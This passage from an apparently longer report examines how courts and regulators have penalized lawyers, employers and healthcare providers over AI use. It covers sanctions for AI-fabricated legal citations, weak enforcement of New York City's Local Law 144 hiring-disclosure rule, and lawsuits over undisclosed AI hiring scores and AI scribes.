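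Saying "the software suggested it" probably won't protect professionals much. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decisions about equally whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

The wording of a notice can shift more blame onto professionals for failures they had little control over. "A radiologist reviewed the result" reassures a patient, but it also leads her to blame the radiologist if the result is wrong. She doesn't learn that the hospital chose the software, set its sensitivity and scheduled too many scans for anyone to examine each one properly. Blaming only the radiologist would leave the hospital free to do the same to the next patient.

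*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants legislators to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), the head of a malpractice insurer says that there are established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. If legislators protected doctors without making anyone else liable, Rosa might know exactly what the software had done and still have nobody to sue.

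Hospitals could say more about their own role without waiting for new laws. Rosa's message already mentions the software and the radiologist, and two more sentences would explain the hospital's responsibility: "The hospital chose this software and checks how well it works. If you think it made a mistake, call the patient safety office, which can tell you what the software reported about your scan."

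## Enforcement so far: who has been caught, and for what

A clinic that does not mention the software in Rosa's message takes a legal risk only if somebody can find out and act on it. The longest public record of penalties over AI concerns lawyers, and most of those lawyers were penalized because they did not check something the software had invented.

It matters whether a court penalized a lawyer for an error or for not disclosing AI use. The penalty was for nondisclosure if the court would have imposed it even had everything the AI wrote been correct, and for the error if the court would have imposed it for the same mistake by a paralegal. Some lawyers have also made things worse by lying about their AI use when a judge questioned them.

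### What courts have punished lawyers for

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about invented citations and other AI fabrications. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of 2026. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, which was more than half over. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered".

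Most of these cases did not end in a professional sanction. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, downloaded the database in October and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116, or about 20%, listed a professional sanction. Another 885 American entries involved people representing themselves. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, although the figures mix fines with awards of the other side's costs.

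*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers fabricated content and not every use of AI in court filings, so it can't show whether courts punish lawyers for not disclosing AI use. A lawyer who ignored a judge's disclosure order and filed a flawless brief would not appear in it. The reasons judges give in individual cases are better evidence, and three decisions from 2026 show how those reasons vary.

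In September the New Mexico Supreme Court held Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. While appealing a client's murder conviction, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case papers. His brief then described police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The court punished him for failing to verify the brief and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

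A first-page note that ChatGPT had helped would not have removed the false testimony. Telling the client, Oscar Sandoval, might have done more good. He presumably sat through his own trial, so he was one of the few people who could have spotted an invented witness in a draft.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. On 8 June Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two from out of state from appearing in the Northern District of Mississippi for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This penalty was also for not checking, since she blamed the lawyers' "practice of blindly relying on technology".

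The remaining case came much closer to punishing lawyers for not disclosing AI use. Two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, filed a federal appeals court brief with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. They blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they eventually admitted it was "probable" that their brief writers had used AI without authorisation. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

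In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit tied the severity of the penalty to the lawyers' repeated lack of candour. The judges thought a lighter penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first moved to correct the brief. A lawyer who discovers an error should immediately tell the court and the other side about it and its source. This is a duty to disclose AI use, but it starts when the lawyer finds the error, so it would not cover a correct brief.

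Other courts have treated candour in the same way. In February the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In Colorado in 2023, a lawyer noticed false cases before a hearing, did not tell the judge and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. Admitting fault can also help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

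It is hard to tell from these cases how much lying added to the penalties, because the cases also differ in the number of false citations and who was responsible for them. But all of them began with false material in a filing. None of these lawyers had to pay money or lost the right to appear merely for leaving out a notice about AI in an accurate document.

That may reflect what is easy to detect more than what judges care about. Anyone who looks up an invented case can discover that it doesn't exist, and opposing lawyers have every reason to check. In October a New York judge who had already ended a case as a sanction ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Nobody has a similar reason to investigate a brief whose citations are all correct. If a lawyer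 in Judge Wang's court used AI to draft an accurate brief and certified otherwise, the other side would find nothing to report.

Courts that find a fabrication often do not learn which software produced it. In 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

### What outsiders can learn about Local Law 144

New York City's hiring law is the best test of a disclosure requirement, because it has been in force since July 2023 and requires a notice whether or not the software makes a mistake. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early attempt to measure how employers were responding. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked for the two documents the law can require, a notice to applicants and an annual audit of the software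 for racial and gender bias.

| Employers | Number | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

An employer with no visible notice may still have been following the law, so the figures don't show that 97% of employers were breaking it. Suppose a student found no notice from the warehouse company. The company might not use software to rank applicants, or it might have put the notice on a page the student never reached. It might have sent the notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. Or it might have decided that its recruiter's opinion outweighed the software's score, in which case the law would not apply under the city's definition.

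The company would be in breach only if it used a tool covered by the law without telling applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because they can't see how much weight the recruiter gave the score. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that had visibly complied, but not those that had broken the law.

Employers' answers fit either explanation. The researchers contacted them to check for documents the students had missed, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, although the city had taken no enforcement action. So the law probably changed some companies' behaviour without any fines.

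In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer who advises employers says several clients dropped their plans for an audit after the city's 2023 rules narrowed the definition of the tools covered. The clients reasoned that they had enough human involvement to keep their tools outside the law. They may have been right, but nobody else checked their conclusion.

Employers also had a reason to conclude that the law did not cover them. An employer that accepts that it is covered has to publish an audit comparing how often the software favours different groups. If one group's rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use the figure as evidence of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it, so the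 published figures may make the software look fairer than it is.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

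The agency's rate was therefore about 3%, and the auditors' was 17 problems for 32 companies, or about 53 for every 100. Timko and Schmidt describe the 17 as potential violations in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and one company could have had several, so the second figure does not mean that 53% of the companies had broken the law. The 32 companies had also already published audits, so they were making some effort. The review could not reveal anything about companies that had published nothing.

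The 17 problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. None concerned applicants who had not received a notice. Still, an agency that overlooked most of the possible problems in documents on public websites seems unlikely to notice that an applicant was never emailed a notice.

The agency mostly relied on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if Owen had lived in New York and guessed that software had ranked him, his complaint would probably not have reached the agency.

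The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its limited resources meant it had to rely mainly on complaints. The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about and the helpline lost most of the test complaints. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations beyond those people complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations fully.

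*Null Compliance* states that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. Either way, employers faced little risk of enforcement.

The city has since taken a tougher tone. The agency got a new commissioner this year, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. In October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public since the audit.

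Illinois employers have had to give notice since January, but the state postponed the rules that would explain how, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there can hardly know yet whether their notices are good enough.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Kistler and another job seeker are suing Eightfold over not being told about its scores, so they would still have a case if the scores were perfectly accurate. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the federal act does not cover software that analyses information applicants have provided for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). No ruling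 on that request seems to be public.

The other prominent American case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that a federal court has let the claims go ahead. Because *Kistler* is about disclosure, a company that told every applicant about its software could avoid a case like that and still lose one like *Mobley*.

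If the *Kistler* theory succeeds, failing to disclose would become much more expensive. The federal act lets people claim $100 to $1,000 each for a wilful violation without proving a loss, so the warehouse company's 500 applicants could claim $50,000 to $500,000 in total. Lawyers would take such cases because they could sue on behalf of all the applicants at once.

### Patients and students

The medical disclosure laws in California and Texas do not give patients an express right to sue. In California, the bodies that license doctors and clinics enforce the law. In Texas, the attorney general is the main enforcer and can seek $5,000 for a negligent violation of SB 1188 and more for a deliberate one. Under HB 149, the attorney general must first give the provider 60 days to fix the violation.

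Patients who object to the secret use of AI have therefore turned to older laws. In November 2025 Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, in a proposed class action. He alleges that an AI scribe recorded his appointment without his knowledge and that his medical notes stated he had agreed to it. California's 1967 law on secret recording lets people claim $5,000 per violation. AB 3030 would not have helped him, because a scribe's note is not a message to the patient.

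Saucedo says he learned about the scribe by reading his own medical notes. Rosa's report would not show that software had rated her nodule unless the radiologist mentioned it. Courts are also familiar with secret recording, since laws against it existed long before AI. No equally old statute covers software reading a scan without the patient's knowledge.

If Saucedo can prove that his notes falsely record his consent, that false record would resemble the lawyers' denials in *LNU v. Blanche*. A hospital that forgot to mention its AI scribe could say that the doctor was busy, but it would have much more trouble explaining a record of a conversation that never took place.

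Students have had more success complaining about wrong marks than about secrecy. In Lowell and Dallas, people could point to the work and the mark, and scores changed. Stapleton and the MBA student objected to the use of AI itself, and neither complaint succeeded. These are only a few cases, but they fit the pattern in the courts.

### Why silence rarely costs anything

Whether professionals are penalized for not disclosing AI use depends largely on whether anyone can notice the omission, who can act on it, how large the penalty is, and how easily professionals can decide that the rule does not apply to them.

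| Rule | Who might notice a breach | Who can act | Possible cost | How to argue that it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's AI disclosure order | The other side, if something in the filing is false | The judge | The judge decides | The software only did research |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An applicant who already suspects software | The city | $500 to $1,500 per violation | The recruiter's view outweighed the score |
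| Fair Credit Reporting Act | An applicant who learns that a score exists | Applicants and federal regulators | $100 to $1,000 per person if wilful | The vendor sells software, not reports |
| Texas SB 1188 | A patient who sees the software named in a record | Mainly the attorney general | $5,000 or more per violation | The software did not help with diagnosis |
| California AB 3030 | A patient who hears that AI wrote a message | Licensing bodies | Licensing action | A nurse reviewed the message |

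Detection seems to matter most. Lawyers face a paid opponent in nearly every case, and courts have caught them even though the usual penalty is modest. Local Law 144 allows larger penalties. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation could cost an employer $547,500 over a year, but that does not deter an employer who expects not to be caught.

An applicant who could claim $1,000 from the warehouse company would rarely hire a lawyer, but a lawyer might represent all 500 applicants. Under Local Law 144 their best hope is the city, and the city's helpline lost most of the test complaints. If applicants had a stronger right to sue, lawyers would also sue over trivial mistakes in notices, and some employers would respond by sending every applicant a vague notice.

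The rule's scope then protects many of the companies that do get noticed. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them. Connecticut's new hiring law, which takes effect in October 2027, will let an employer skip the disclosure when it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were dealing with an automated tool. That exception makes sense for a chatbot that identifies itself as one, but employers should not be able to use it for a ranking that applicants never see, though some may try.

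Legislators could solve much of the detection problem by requiring an answer from everyone. Judge Wang requires a certificate even from lawyers who used no AI, so the court clerk can spot a breach by checking for a missing certificate. New York could require every job advert to answer one factual question: "Does software score, rank or reject applicants before a person reads their applications?" A student with 30 minutes could then tell which employers had failed to answer. The question does not ask whether the software "substantially assists" a decision, so a company that uses such software, like the warehouse company, would have to answer yes even if it overstated its recruiter's role.

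Some employers would lie, but a false answer is easier to punish than silence because nobody has to argue about whether the employer owed a notice. The company's own records would show when the software ranked Owen and that nobody had opened his application.
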